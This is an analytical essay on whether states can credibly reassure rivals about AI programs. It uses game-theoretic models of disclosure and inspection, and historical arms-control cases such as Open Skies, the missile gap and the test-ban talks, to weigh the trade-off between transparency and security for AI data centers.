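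Patell and Guest think their measures would probably not fully reassure a rival convinced that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to abuse it. A major policy effort and technical breakthroughs might still make a promise of restraint credible to such a rival. They consider a less certain rival more realistic, and the arithmetic supports their view that it would be easier to reassure. For example, a rival that thinks the program has only a 56 percent chance of producing a decisive advantage can tolerate a 27 percent chance that the owner will turn aggressive, compared with 15 percent if the advantage were certain. Several weak measures together might keep the rival's estimate of that chance below 27 percent. This higher tolerance depends on doubts about the technology, which may fade as AI improves.

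### Why evidence doesn't have to be costly

Checkable evidence works because a hostile state cannot produce it, however much it would give up to do so. A dominance-seeking state that would gain 100 by avoiding an attack would give up 40 to look peaceful, but it can't show inspectors an empty hall if the hall is full of chips running military research. This remains true if avoiding an attack is worth 1,000, so high stakes don't undermine evidence in the way they undermine a costly signal. A peaceful state also doesn't have to sacrifice anything to be believed. If an electricity meter reading settles the question and the rival trusts the meter, the evidence works even if the reading cost almost nothing.

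High stakes give a state more reason to forge evidence, so the method of checking it has to be hard to cheat. Evidence can also only establish facts that already exist, so it doesn't solve the commitment problem.

### Why silence can look like guilt

If a state could prove that its program was harmless but doesn't, a rival may conclude that the program is dangerous. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently published this unravelling argument in 1981. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes how it works for companies. The company with the best news discloses it, so investors infer that the silent companies have worse news. The company with the next-best news then discloses to set itself apart from the rest, and the process continues until every company has disclosed.

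Suppose a state has one of four AI programs, all equally likely, and a fully informed rival would put the chance that they are bids for dominance at 10, 20, 50 and 80 percent. The rival attacks if it puts the chance above 30 percent. If the state would stay silent with any of the four, the rival uses the average of 40 percent and attacks. A state with either of the two safest programs would therefore rather prove it. Once the rival expects this, it takes silence to mean one of the other two, which average 65 percent. If the rival can only attack or hold back, a state with the 50 percent program gains nothing from proof, because the rival would still attack. If the rival can also choose milder measures, this state has a reason to disclose too, and the rival then takes silence to mean the most dangerous program.

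The pressure to disclose depends on how suspicious the rival is at the start. If the four programs averaged 25 percent, the rival would not attack a silent state, and even the safest state would not need to prove anything.

The argument also fails when disclosure would do the peaceful state more harm than it prevents. If the state loses 25 instead of 5 by opening its program, it will stay silent, because avoiding an attack is worth only 20 to it. The rival then can't treat silence as proof of guilt. This could easily happen with AI, because the records that show what a program is for may also contain valuable trade secrets or help an attacker choose targets.

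If nobody can check a government's claim that its AI program is harmless, every government will make that claim, and a rival will have little reason to believe it. Partial checks only partly solve this problem. A government can honestly show inspectors ten data centers and still not prove that it has no others.

A state may also stay silent for innocent reasons. Other governments overlooked this when they took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign of hidden weapons. A government may not know exactly what private companies do in their data centers, or may have no records that would convince a foreigner. The title of the CLS Blue Sky Blog article refers to another reason, that a sender may not know what its audience wants to hear. This is a problem for a state whose rivals fear different things.

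A peaceful government that stays silent because it cannot prove it is harmless is in more danger once other governments disclose. Suppose 100 governments look the same from outside, but 80 are peaceful and 20 seek dominance. If all of them are silent, a rival puts the chance that any one of them seeks dominance at 20 percent and doesn't attack. If 40 of the peaceful governments then prove that they are harmless, 40 peaceful governments and 20 dangerous ones remain silent. The chance that a silent government is dangerous is now 33 percent, which is high enough for the rival to attack.

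### What a peaceful purpose is worth

A government may say, perhaps truthfully, that its AI is for science and business, but a model that serves a hospital can also serve a weapons laboratory. Private ownership doesn't prove that a model is only for civilian use either. Patell and Guest note that the Pentagon has awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. They also cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted when DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed human players at the board game Go. The analysts saw the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

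Proof of civilian use has little value if a dominance-seeking program could offer it too. Suppose 90 percent of peaceful programs and 80 percent of dominance-seeking ones could prove that they mostly serve civilian customers. A rival that initially thought there was a 40 percent chance that a program sought dominance would lower its estimate only to 37 percent after seeing the proof, and would still attack. If only 20 percent of dominance-seeking programs could offer the proof, the rival's estimate would fall to 13 percent.

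A government needs to show its rival something that would be hard to reconcile with a bid for dominance, such as a limit on military work that covers all its largest data centers. Showing that a model refuses military requests is weaker evidence, because anyone who has the model weights can remove the training that makes it refuse at little expense. The rival would have to check that nobody had altered the model since the last inspection. A promise that outsiders can test repeatedly is worth more than a general statement of peaceful purpose, because the rival may discover a breach in time to respond.

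## How information that reassures can also help an attacker

Inspectors who confirm that a data center does ordinary commercial work also see where its power lines enter, how its cooling works and who guards its doors. In the attack rule, q × s × L > C, their visit may lower q, the rival's belief that the program is a bid for dominance, but it may also raise s, the chance that an attack would stop the program.

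In the base case, where L is 100, C is 15 and s is 0.5, cutting q from 0.4 to 0.2 is enough to prevent an attack. But if the same disclosure also raises s to 0.8, the rival's expected gain from attacking is 0.2 × 0.8 × 100, or 16. That exceeds the cost of 15, so the rival attacks.

Disclosure can lead to an attack on a government that was safe before. A rival that starts with q at 0.25 expects to gain 12.5 and holds back. After the disclosure, it trusts the government more, which lowers q to 0.2, but it attacks because it now knows how. Better information may also lower C. If C falls to 12, a rival with q at 0.2 needs only an s above 0.6.

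Information that a state discloses to prove its good behaviour can also help an opponent learn how to fight it. This is the transparency-security trade-off. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that it is the main obstacle to arms control.

### A deal that both states would keep

The model has two players, a host that may try to arm itself and a rival that wants to prevent this. In each period the rival either takes costly action, such as an attack or an arms build-up, or offers the host a share of whatever they are disputing. The host chooses whether to be open or closed to monitoring. An open host might admit inspectors, allow flights overhead or report on its own activities. If the host is closed, the rival has only its spies and satellites. A host that accepts the offer then decides whether to invest in arms. The investment may fail,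 and the rival may or may not notice the attempt, but success is obvious to everyone.

Without a deal, the host stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict. The rival already knows that the host will arm, so, as Coe and Vaynman point out in their appendix, the host isn't hiding its intentions.

A deal has to meet a transparency requirement, meaning that the rival would notice cheating often enough to make it unprofitable. If the rival can see that much only with the host's cooperation, the deal also has to meet a security requirement. The host must not reveal so much that the rival would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

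A deal without inspections only has to meet the transparency requirement. It is possible when

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

where

- δ is the discount factor, the weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one;
- λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within a period;
- τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt;
- S is the surplus, the value that both states together save by avoiding arming and conflict;
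- G is what the host gains by arming successfully, compared with being caught and punished;
- k is the cost of one attempt.

The left side is the reward the host expects to lose by cheating. The right side is the host's temptation to cheat, which is its expected gain from arming minus the cost. The rival can offer the host up to the whole surplus for good behaviour, and withdraws the offer if the host succeeds in arming or if the rival detects a failed attempt.

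Suppose δ is 0.9, λ is 0.1, S is 5, k is 0.3 and G is 20. The temptation is then 0.9 × 0.1 × 20 − 0.3, or 1.5, and the deal passes only if the rival's chance of detecting an attempt is above about 0.26. If the chance is 0.2, the host expects to lose only 1.26 by cheating, so the deal fails. If it is 0.5, the host expects to lose about 2.5, so the deal passes.

If spies and satellites can't reach that level, the host can open itself to inspection. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections had no effect on the military balance, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Debs and Monteiro had attributed wars over arming to poor detection, but a state can usually fix this by allowing inspections. Coe and Vaynman therefore attribute the problem to the rival, which can't commit to not using what it learns.

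The security requirement shows how this can prevent a deal. Suppose the disputed prize is worth 3 per period, or 30 in total at this discount factor. If the rival attacks a closed host, the rival gets 20, the host gets 5 and the fighting destroys 5. If the host arms successfully, its position is worth 25. These values are consistent with the surplus of 5 and the gain of 20 used above.

The deal has to give the rival at least as much as it could expect from attacking the host once inspectors have been let in, and give the host at least as much as it could expect from expelling them and arming. Expelling the inspectors and arming gives the host a one-in-ten chance of 25 and otherwise leaves it with 5, which is worth about 6.7 after the cost of arming. The two amounts can total at most 30, so a deal is still possible if the rival's expected gain from attacking rises from 20 to about 23.3.

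A deal is possible if inspections raise the rival's prospects to 22, because the claims then add up to 28.7. If inspections raise them to 24, the claims add up to 30.7, and no division of the prize satisfies both states. With a detection chance of 0.5 and a war that still destroys 5, the host would not cheat secretly in either case, so the second deal fails only because the inspections reveal too much.

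Fast technical progress makes both requirements harder to meet. If λ doubles to 0.2, the rival needs a detection chance of about 67 percent instead of 26, and its gain from an attack must be no more than 21.3, down from 23.3. An AI program that might suddenly speed up its own research would therefore need closer inspection but could safely reveal less.

In the model, the rival may miss an attempt to arm but never detects one falsely. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make deals harder to sustain, because an honest host could be punished. False alarms are a serious risk with AI, since a large commercial training run may look like a military one. Results are similar in a version of the model where both states can arm, and a severe trade-off for either state can prevent a deal.

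The severity of the trade-off depends on what else inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman compare a country with a free press and sites owned by civilian firms to one where the military runs the sites and the government conceals much of its business. Inspectors would learn less new information in the first country. Equal access to American and Chinese data centers might therefore carry unequal risks.

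### Battleships, aircraft and missiles

The great powers tried to limit several kinds of weapons between the world wars, but reached agreement mainly on warships. The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 restricted the size, total tonnage and guns of large ships without providing for inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. British naval officials accepted that they might miss small breaches of the tonnage limits, but expected to notice large ones. The treaties held down naval competition until the mid-1930s.

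Armies and air forces were harder to check. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made commercial aircraft could switch to bombers. France insisted on inspections. The victors of the First World War had already tried close supervision in Germany, and British and French officials believed it had worked.

Britain refused to accept the same supervision. Some of its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The Admiralty thought this shortage, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", was tolerable only while other countries didn't know about it. France would also have learned from inspections how little Britain's promise to defend it against Germany was worth. American officials worried that Japan would find out too much about the defences of the Philippines.

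Much of the British evidence comes from internal government papers, so the fear of exposure was probably more than an excuse given to foreign negotiators. This evidence doesn't prove that the powers would have agreed to limit armies and aircraft if inspections had been harmless. Coe and Vaynman considered another explanation, that states wanted to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. They found little support for it in the records, since each state tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive.

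The same problem appeared early in the Cold War. A 1951 CIA estimate warned that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide weapons but would expose more American secrets. It recommended limiting inspections even though the United States would learn less. A 1963 paper for the American arms control agency, which Coe and Vaynman quote in their appendix, identified the main Soviet objection as military, because access to Soviet territory might reveal targets and make it easier to destroy Soviet forces in a first strike.

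The United States and the Soviet Union later found a way to inspect intermediate-range missiles, which were too small and mobile for satellites to track. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile facility at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and radar.

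In the second round, which led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Americans asked for access to only one production site. They also devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals resisted inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. Mikhail Gorbachev was also trying to improve relations with the West, so safer inspections may not fully explain the agreement. But the trade-off between reassuring a rival and helping it attack evidently depended on the design of the inspections as well as on the weapons.

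A third case, Iraq, led to war after its government obstructed inspections that it believed would help the United States overthrow it.

### Where AI data centers fit

An attempt in 1964 to freeze the number of long-range missiles failed after the United States demanded extensive inspections. The SALT I agreement of 1972 limited missile launchers without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which could count silos and submarines, though not the missiles themselves. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, think it also mattered that American analysts had become able to tell Soviet missiles from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s it kept its missiles in silos and launched its larger space rockets from well-known sites.

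Better cameras might make AI agreements possible if Coe and Vaynman are right, but Vaynman and Volpe's argument implies that cameras will help only if military and civilian data centers start to look different.

Vaynman and Volpe explain such outcomes with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on a technology's physical features, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look more closely, and the higher the integration, the more unrelated secrets a closer look exposes.

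They examined 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles after 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements that relied on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and drones: no agreements |

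Nuclear technology offers the most hopeful comparison. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to see what it is making. But nuclear plants are mostly separate from the rest of a country's industry and armed forces, so inspectors learn little about its tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials feared that inspections would let the Soviet Union steal industrial secrets. They also saw that inspections would let the Soviet Union check that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

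Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a dead zone. Anti-satellite weapons were in it in the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle counted as a weapon. By then satellites also served much of the economy and the armed forces, and the Reagan administration warned that inspections could reveal too much about both. Three sets of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed. The only agreement reached in the five dead-zone cases was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems.

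Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, and predict that efforts to control it will face insurmountable challenges. But they didn't test this. Their data cover weapons and the vehicles that carry them, but not technologies that only improve other weapons. They are also thinking mainly of AI software, whose purpose may be hidden deep in its code, rather than data centers, which are large buildings.

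The building that houses a large computing cluster is fairly easy to recognise, but its use is hard to determine because an operator can switch between military and commercial training runs without changing anything visible from outside. Military and civilian uses are highly integrated wherever one site serves businesses, intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) therefore places large clusters between missile silos, which are easy to observe, and biotechnology, which is hard to observe.

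The difficulty therefore depends on what a government wants to prove. It can show that it has a certain number of large data centers without revealing what they are used for. But it has to overcome the problems of the dead zone to show that none of them is training a model for military research.

A government could make inspections safer by moving its most advanced training to sites that do nothing else. Inspectors would see fewer unrelated secrets, as they do at nuclear plants. But an attacker would have fewer targets and could hit them without disrupting hospitals or banks. If the move raised s from 0.5 to 0.8, the rival would hold back only if it estimated q to be below about 0.19, compared with 0.30 before.

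For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest agreements that govern use instead of possession. Outsiders can often see the effects of an action even when they can't see the capability behind it, but they can then respond only after the damage is done. A rival that fears another state will gain a decisive strategic advantage is unlikely to accept this, because by then it might be unable to respond at all.

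### Whether better analysis would help

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, doubts that better technology will remove the trade-off. He considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. A joint technical body would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and other evidence.

Software that could find an undeclared run in such records could also extract secrets from them. A series of reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images and data on power consumption and hiring, even limited records might reveal when a new model is due or how quickly a state could mobilise its chips.

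Daley expects this to create a feedback loop. A state that fears what others could infer will hand over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access, much as opponents of a nuclear test ban did. More access makes the original fear worse, so a better monitoring system could make agreement less likely.

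The argument is stronger for some kinds of monitoring than for others. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, distinguishes what a state can observe by itself from what it can learn only with the other side's cooperation. Better satellites, and software that sorts their images, make agreements easier because the rival needs less cooperation from the host. But AI tools used in inspections make agreements harder, because the host can't tell how much the software will extract from a given record, and the rival won't want to reveal the software to prove its limits.

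Vaynman also expects AI to help states hide violations, for instance by faking satellite images or disguising a tank so that software classifies it as a delivery truck. On balance, she thinks AI makes agreements less likely. Image recognition has improved since she wrote, so the disguises may work less well now, but fake images have also improved.

Better spying by a rival can even make disclosure safer. As Vaynman notes, inspectors don't endanger a base by learning its location if commercial satellite images already show it. Suppose a rival's satellites and hackers have raised s to 0.8 without the host's help. With q at 0.4, the rival expects to gain 32 from an attack. If the host then discloses facts that lower q to 0.15 without revealing anything new about the rival's targets, s stays at 0.8, the expected gain falls to 12, and the rival holds back.

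Daley's loop also depends on how much data the rival needs. In the example with a prize of 30, suppose better software raises the detection chance from 0.5 to 0.8, but also raises the rival's prospects in an attack from 22 to 24. The deal then fails, although it would have worked with the weaker software. But if the better software needs only half the records to reach a detection chance of 0.5, the host can hand over less and may end up safer. Daley has no measurements showing which effect would be larger. He considers it unproven that monitors could separate evidence of compliance from the surrounding secrets when the other side is a hostile state.

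He also limits his argument to rivals that don't expect a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If they did, he says, the leader would have no incentive to accept monitoring. This excludes the situation in which a preventive attack is most likely. A leader that feared such an attack might still have a reason to open its program, but it would be giving information to a rival already considering where to strike.

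Daley's most troubling point for such a government is that a rival can keep today's records and study them later with better software. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a host that expels the inspectors regains the security it had before they came, but in reality the rival keeps the records. Some, such as last year's schedule of training runs, soon lose their value, but a plan of a data center's power supply stays useful for as long as the building stands.

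## Open Skies and the Soviet case for secrecy

In July 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to trade this kind of lasting information with the Soviet Union. Each country would give the other a plan of its military installations and allow the other to photograph them from the air. The Soviet Union refused and kept its forces hidden from a stronger rival. For several years this secrecy made the Soviet Union look far better armed than it was.

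### The offer at Geneva

The leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met in Geneva that month to discuss Germany, European security and disarmament. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference* includes Eisenhower's speech of 21 July, in which he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange "a complete blueprint of our military establishments". Each country would also provide facilities for the other to fly reconnaissance aircraft, take any pictures it chose and carry them home to study. The proposal soon became known as Open Skies.

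The plan was meant to prevent surprise attack and did not limit any weapon. Eisenhower admitted that his government knew of no way to confirm by inspection that nuclear weapons had been eliminated, or to check reliably what a country spent on arms. Aerial photography was meant only to reveal preparations for a large attack. A week later he confirmed to his advisers that the blueprints would not include nuclear weapon designs.

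The idea came from a panel of experts that met at Quantico, Virginia, in June and called for free overflights and mutual inspection of military installations. Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to the president, discussed these ideas in Paris with several senior defence officials and Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser. They recommended the ideas to Eisenhower by telegram two days before the speech. The planners agreed to keep the proposal secret from the British, the French and most of the American delegation.

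### How far the offer was sincere

Some American officials thought the Quantico panel was more interested in winning an argument than in reaching an agreement. Taquey (1955), in *Critique of the Quantico Papers*, complained that the panel had avoided any concession. He thought it beneath a president's dignity "to make proposals which we know the enemy will reject". In July Rockefeller brought the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, a booklet for the president titled "Psychological Strategy at Geneva". Dulles (1955) recorded in *Memorandum of a Conversation* that many of its proposals departed from State Department policy, but his main objection was that Rockefeller was competing with him as an adviser.

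Records of private meetings suggest that Eisenhower would have gone through with the exchange. The State Department's *July 20, 1955*, a set of notes on its documents, quotes the diplomat Livingston Merchant on a meeting the evening before the speech. Nobody there argued against Open Skies, and the main question was whether to present it alone or as part of a broader statement on disarmament.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) describes a top-secret meeting a week after the speech. Dulles urged his colleagues not to treat the plan as a propaganda stunt. He wanted to send Moscow a detailed note and to avoid criticising the Soviets for at least a month. Eisenhower was willing to accept some Soviet inspection proposals in return. These statements are somewhat more credible because the speakers had no foreign audience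 to impress.

But Dulles also told the meeting that Geneva had put the Soviet Union on the defensive. If the Soviets accepted, the United States would get photographs it badly wanted, and if they refused, they would look like the obstacle to peace. *Open Skies*, a study of the proposal and its later revival, describes two aims: to test whether the Soviets were serious about disarmament and to lift the secrecy around their military. *Appendix Seven*, an online supplement by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, calls the plan "admittedly very one-sided". The offer could therefore be sincere and still be a bad deal for the Soviets.

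### The Soviet reply

The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, responded politely to the Open Skies proposal in the conference room, but Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, rejected it at the buffet afterwards. Bohlen (1955), the American ambassador to Moscow, described the reaction as "100 percent negative" in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet*. Khrushchev said the flights would only let each side's intelligence services confirm the fragmentary information they already had. Eisenhower wrote in his memoirs that Khrushchev called the plan an espionage plot. Khrushchev also objected that it would leave existing weapons in place and even allow for more.

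Eisenhower then told Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that during the war Zhukov would have paid a great many rubles for good photographs of enemy positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed this was true in wartime. Eisenhower replied that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both sides. Both arguments were correct, because a photograph that reassures in peacetime can still guide an attack if war breaks out.

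The Soviet Union was willing to accept some kinds of inspection. Its plan of 10 May called for limits on armed forces, a phased ban on nuclear weapons, and inspectors at places such as ports and airports. Khrushchev said the inspectors would reveal any forward movement of troops. Eisenhower thought the plan would need too many people and focused too much on land warfare. Inspectors at fixed posts would also have shown much less of Soviet bomber bases and arms factories than American cameras would.

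As negotiations continued at the United Nations, the United States offered in October 1955 to extend aerial inspection to other countries, which would have covered its own bases overseas, but the Soviets did not accept. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors*, an American critique from the period, the Soviets at one point agreed to make aerial reconnaissance a remote part of disarmament, but later said it had nothing to do with disarmament. The article argued that the United States had given the Soviets a bargaining asset by committing itself so publicly to the plan.

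Khrushchev later insisted that disarmament had to come first. In the State Department's *Memorandum for the Files*, an American official reports Khrushchev's position that countries could accept any kind of control once they had disarmed, because they would then be "open". This order would have protected the Soviet Union, since an attacker would gain little from maps of empty bases. But the United States would have had to disarm without knowing whether the Soviets were doing the same.

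### Equal access and unequal gains

Eisenhower himself made the best argument for the Soviet position. At breakfast with the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, the day before the speech, he said he would accept inspection of all American installations because the Soviets already knew where they were. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President's Breakfast* (1955) gives his example, the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State. An official report published after the war included a plan of the site, which he called "a perfect bomber's map". He didn't think the United States would lose anything by allowing overflights.

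Suppose each country has 100 important military sites. The Soviet Union knows where 90 of the American sites are, while the United States knows where only 30 of the Soviet sites are. If flights under the same rules for both countries raise both figures to 95, the Soviet Union learns the locations of five more sites and the United States learns 65, thirteen times as many.

The offer also revealed little about American intentions, since a hostile United States would have been especially keen to photograph Soviet bases. The flights would have been more informative than the offer, because they could show whether bombers at an airfield were preparing to take off, which a published map can't. Some Americans also thought openness was dangerous for their own country. William Knowland, the Republican leader in the Senate, imagined hundreds of Soviet planes dropping nuclear bombs during supposedly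 peaceful flights. Dulles replied that the plan would need relatively few aircraft.

Soviet secrecy also protected targets. American bombers could reach much of the Soviet Union, but their crews needed to know where the targets were. Early in 1956 the American air force released hundreds of balloons with cameras to drift across Soviet territory, which suggests how much it wanted this information.

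Secrecy also hid how weak the Soviet Union was. Suppose that in the attack rule, q × s × L > C, q is 0.5, s is 0.6 and L is 100. The rival then expects an attack to spare it a loss of 30. If it thinks Soviet retaliation would cost it 50, it holds back. If photographs show that the Soviets have few bombers and the rival lowers its estimate of C to 20, it attacks. The photographs would prevent this only if they also reduced q to below a third, and pictures of airfields are weak evidence of what a government intends. American policy papers rejected preventive war in the mid-1950s, but the Soviet leaders could not be sure that this policy would last.

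### The bombers and missiles that did not exist

The Soviet Union also exaggerated its strength. In July 1955, the month of the Geneva meeting, ten of its new Bison long-range bombers flew over an air show near Moscow. According to the usual account, they then circled out of sight and returned with eight more, so that observers thought they had seen 28. American analysts could only guess how many bombers Soviet factories would produce. They forecast up to 800 heavy bombers by 1960, and American politicians began to speak of a bomber gap.

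The U-2, an American spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, began crossing the Soviet Union in July 1956. Its photographs of bomber bases that month showed no Bisons. Less than a year after refusing Open Skies, the Soviet Union was therefore losing the secret its refusal had protected, without getting any flights over the United States in return.

Fear of a missile gap followed. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first missile that could reach another continent, and in October a version of the same rocket put the satellite Sputnik into orbit. Khrushchev claimed the country was producing missiles like sausages. In November 1959 he told journalists that a single factory had turned out 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. Foreigners could see that the rocket worked, but they could not see how many the Soviets had.

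The missile was a poor weapon. It needed an enormous launch site and many hours of preparation, so the Soviet leadership deployed very few and waited for a better design. The American estimates and the actual numbers are given below.

| American forecast or estimate | Number expected | Number that existed |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 forecast of heavy bombers in 1960 | Up to 800 | Fewer than 200 |
| 1958 forecast of intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962 | 500 | A few dozen at the end of 1962 |
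| June 1961 estimate of missile launchers | 50 to 100 | About 4 |
| September 1961 estimate of missile launchers | 10 to 25 | About 4 |

The U-2 made only about two dozen flights over the Soviet Union before a Soviet missile shot one down on 1 May 1960. The flights had found no sign of a large missile force, but they had covered too little of the country to rule one out. In August 1960 the United States recovered the first film from a spy satellite, and it covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961 satellites had photographed enough of the country for analysts to abandon the idea of a large hidden force.

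On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, made the American conclusion public, so the Soviet Union's rival chose when to expose its secret. He told a business audience in Virginia that after a Soviet surprise attack the United States could still strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets could deliver by striking first. He described an American arsenal of about 600 long-range bombers, dozens of intercontinental missiles and six submarines carrying nuclear missiles. He also said the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Americans had to believe the Kremlin's boasts.

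### What secrecy bought and cost

For a few years, secrecy made the Soviet Union seem much stronger than it was. Khrushchev used this apparent strength to demand that the Western powers leave Berlin, but they stayed. It is harder to judge whether secrecy also prevented an attack, because the American government doesn't seem to have been close to starting a war.

Events after the secret came out partly support the Soviet fears. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, planned a small surprise attack on the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces. The plan seemed feasible because American intelligence now suggested there were few targets. President Kennedy didn't carry it out. Some Soviet weapons might have survived, and hundreds of shorter-range missiles and bombers could still have devastated Western Europe. The Soviet Union's exposed weakness made an attack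 more attractive, but C was still high enough to prevent it.

The main drawback of secrecy was that the United States armed against a force that did not exist. In 1957 an official committee led by the businessman Rowan Gaither warned Eisenhower that American bombers might soon be vulnerable to a Soviet missile attack. It recommended many more missiles and a large program of fallout shelters. Few documents had been as influential, according to the preface to the Joint Committee on Defense Production's 1976 reprint of the report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and sped up missile production after taking office. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 missiles on 41 submarines.

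Soviet secrecy explains only part of the build-up. The Kennedy administration kept adding missiles after it knew that the gap favoured the United States, partly because the armed services and Congress wanted more and partly because the Soviet force might grow. But years of alarm had made large programs popular and hard to cancel. The build-up left the Soviet Union further behind than a slower one would have. In 1962 Khrushchev tried to put medium-range missiles in Cuba, and historians generally think he did so partly to make up for this weakness.

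Soviet secrecy led analysts to make high bomber forecasts even before Khrushchev's most extravagant missile claims. When they couldn't see how many bombers a factory had built, they tended to estimate from its capacity.

Eisenhower learned from the U-2 that the bomber gap was false, and he had growing reason to doubt the missile gap. But he couldn't publish the evidence without revealing the flights, so Congress and the newspapers kept believing in both. A government that hopes foreign spies will discover its program is harmless should expect the same difficulty. The rival's leader may know the program is harmless and still face public demands to act against it.

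### When ambiguity deters

Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström made a formal case for this kind of secrecy in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008). In their model, a big power faces a small power that may have acquired weapons of mass destruction and can either allow or refuse inspections. Inspections would show that an unarmed small power is safe to attack. Refusing them leaves open the possibility that it is armed, and this doubt can partly substitute for weapons.

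Suppose a big power would gain 40 by attacking an unarmed state but lose 60 by attacking an armed one. If it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the state is armed, it expects to lose 10 on average by attacking, so it doesn't attack. An unarmed state is therefore safe as long as the big power can't check whether it is armed. The big power may benefit too, because a state already protected by ambiguity has less reason to build weapons.

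But the bluff works only if it is plausible. In this example, the big power attacks if it thinks the chance that the state is armed is below 40 percent. If it believed that such states usually relied on ambiguity instead of building weapons, it would stop fearing them. The unarmed states are safe only because enough of the others do arm. Ambiguity also fails once the big power can see for itself whether a state is armed, as the United States did with satellites.

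The big power also has to fear the weapons more than it wants to destroy them. An attacker that wants to stop a program before it succeeds responds to doubt differently from the opportunistic attacker in this example. In the base case of the attack rule, a 50 percent chance that the program is a bid for dominance gives this attacker an expected benefit of 25, which exceeds the 15 it would lose by attacking. The doubt that deters the opportunistic attacker therefore leads this one to attack. Saddam Hussein later had this kind of trouble with his ambiguity about Iraq's weapons, because he faced more than one enemy.

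Ambiguity about a finished weapon is more likely to deter an attack than ambiguity about an unfinished program. A rival that suspects a state of hiding missiles has to worry that they will be fired in response. An AI model still in training cannot retaliate, and the rival may think that waiting will only let it become more dangerous. Ambiguity about an AI program is therefore more likely to deter if the AI already helps defend the state, for example by running cyberattacks in retaliation.

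Secrecy also helped the Soviet Union bluff. According to the unravelling argument, a state with impressive weapons should show them off, so silence should suggest weakness. But the Soviet Union was secretive about nearly everything, including street maps, so outsiders could infer little about the size of its missile force from its refusal to show it. A country that usually publishes information about its AI industry and suddenly stops can't expect its silence to reveal as little.

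### Three inspections or seven

By 1963 satellites could count large launch sites, but they couldn't identify the cause of an underground tremor. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors might have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year. The United States had once asked for about twenty and now wanted seven.

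Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so agreeing on five might not have produced a treaty. The Soviet Union also saw each visit as an opportunity for spying.

A calculation shows why technical evidence couldn't settle the question. Suppose there are 20 suspicious tremors in a year and inspectors choose at random which ones to visit.

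| Secret tests among the 20 tremors | Chance of visiting at least one with 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 5 | 60% | 92% |

Three inspections may be a reasonable deterrent if a single secret test is worth little and a cheater needs a whole series, but even seven are too few if one test could make a big difference. Scientists can estimate the chance of detecting a test, but governments have to decide how much one undetected test would matter.

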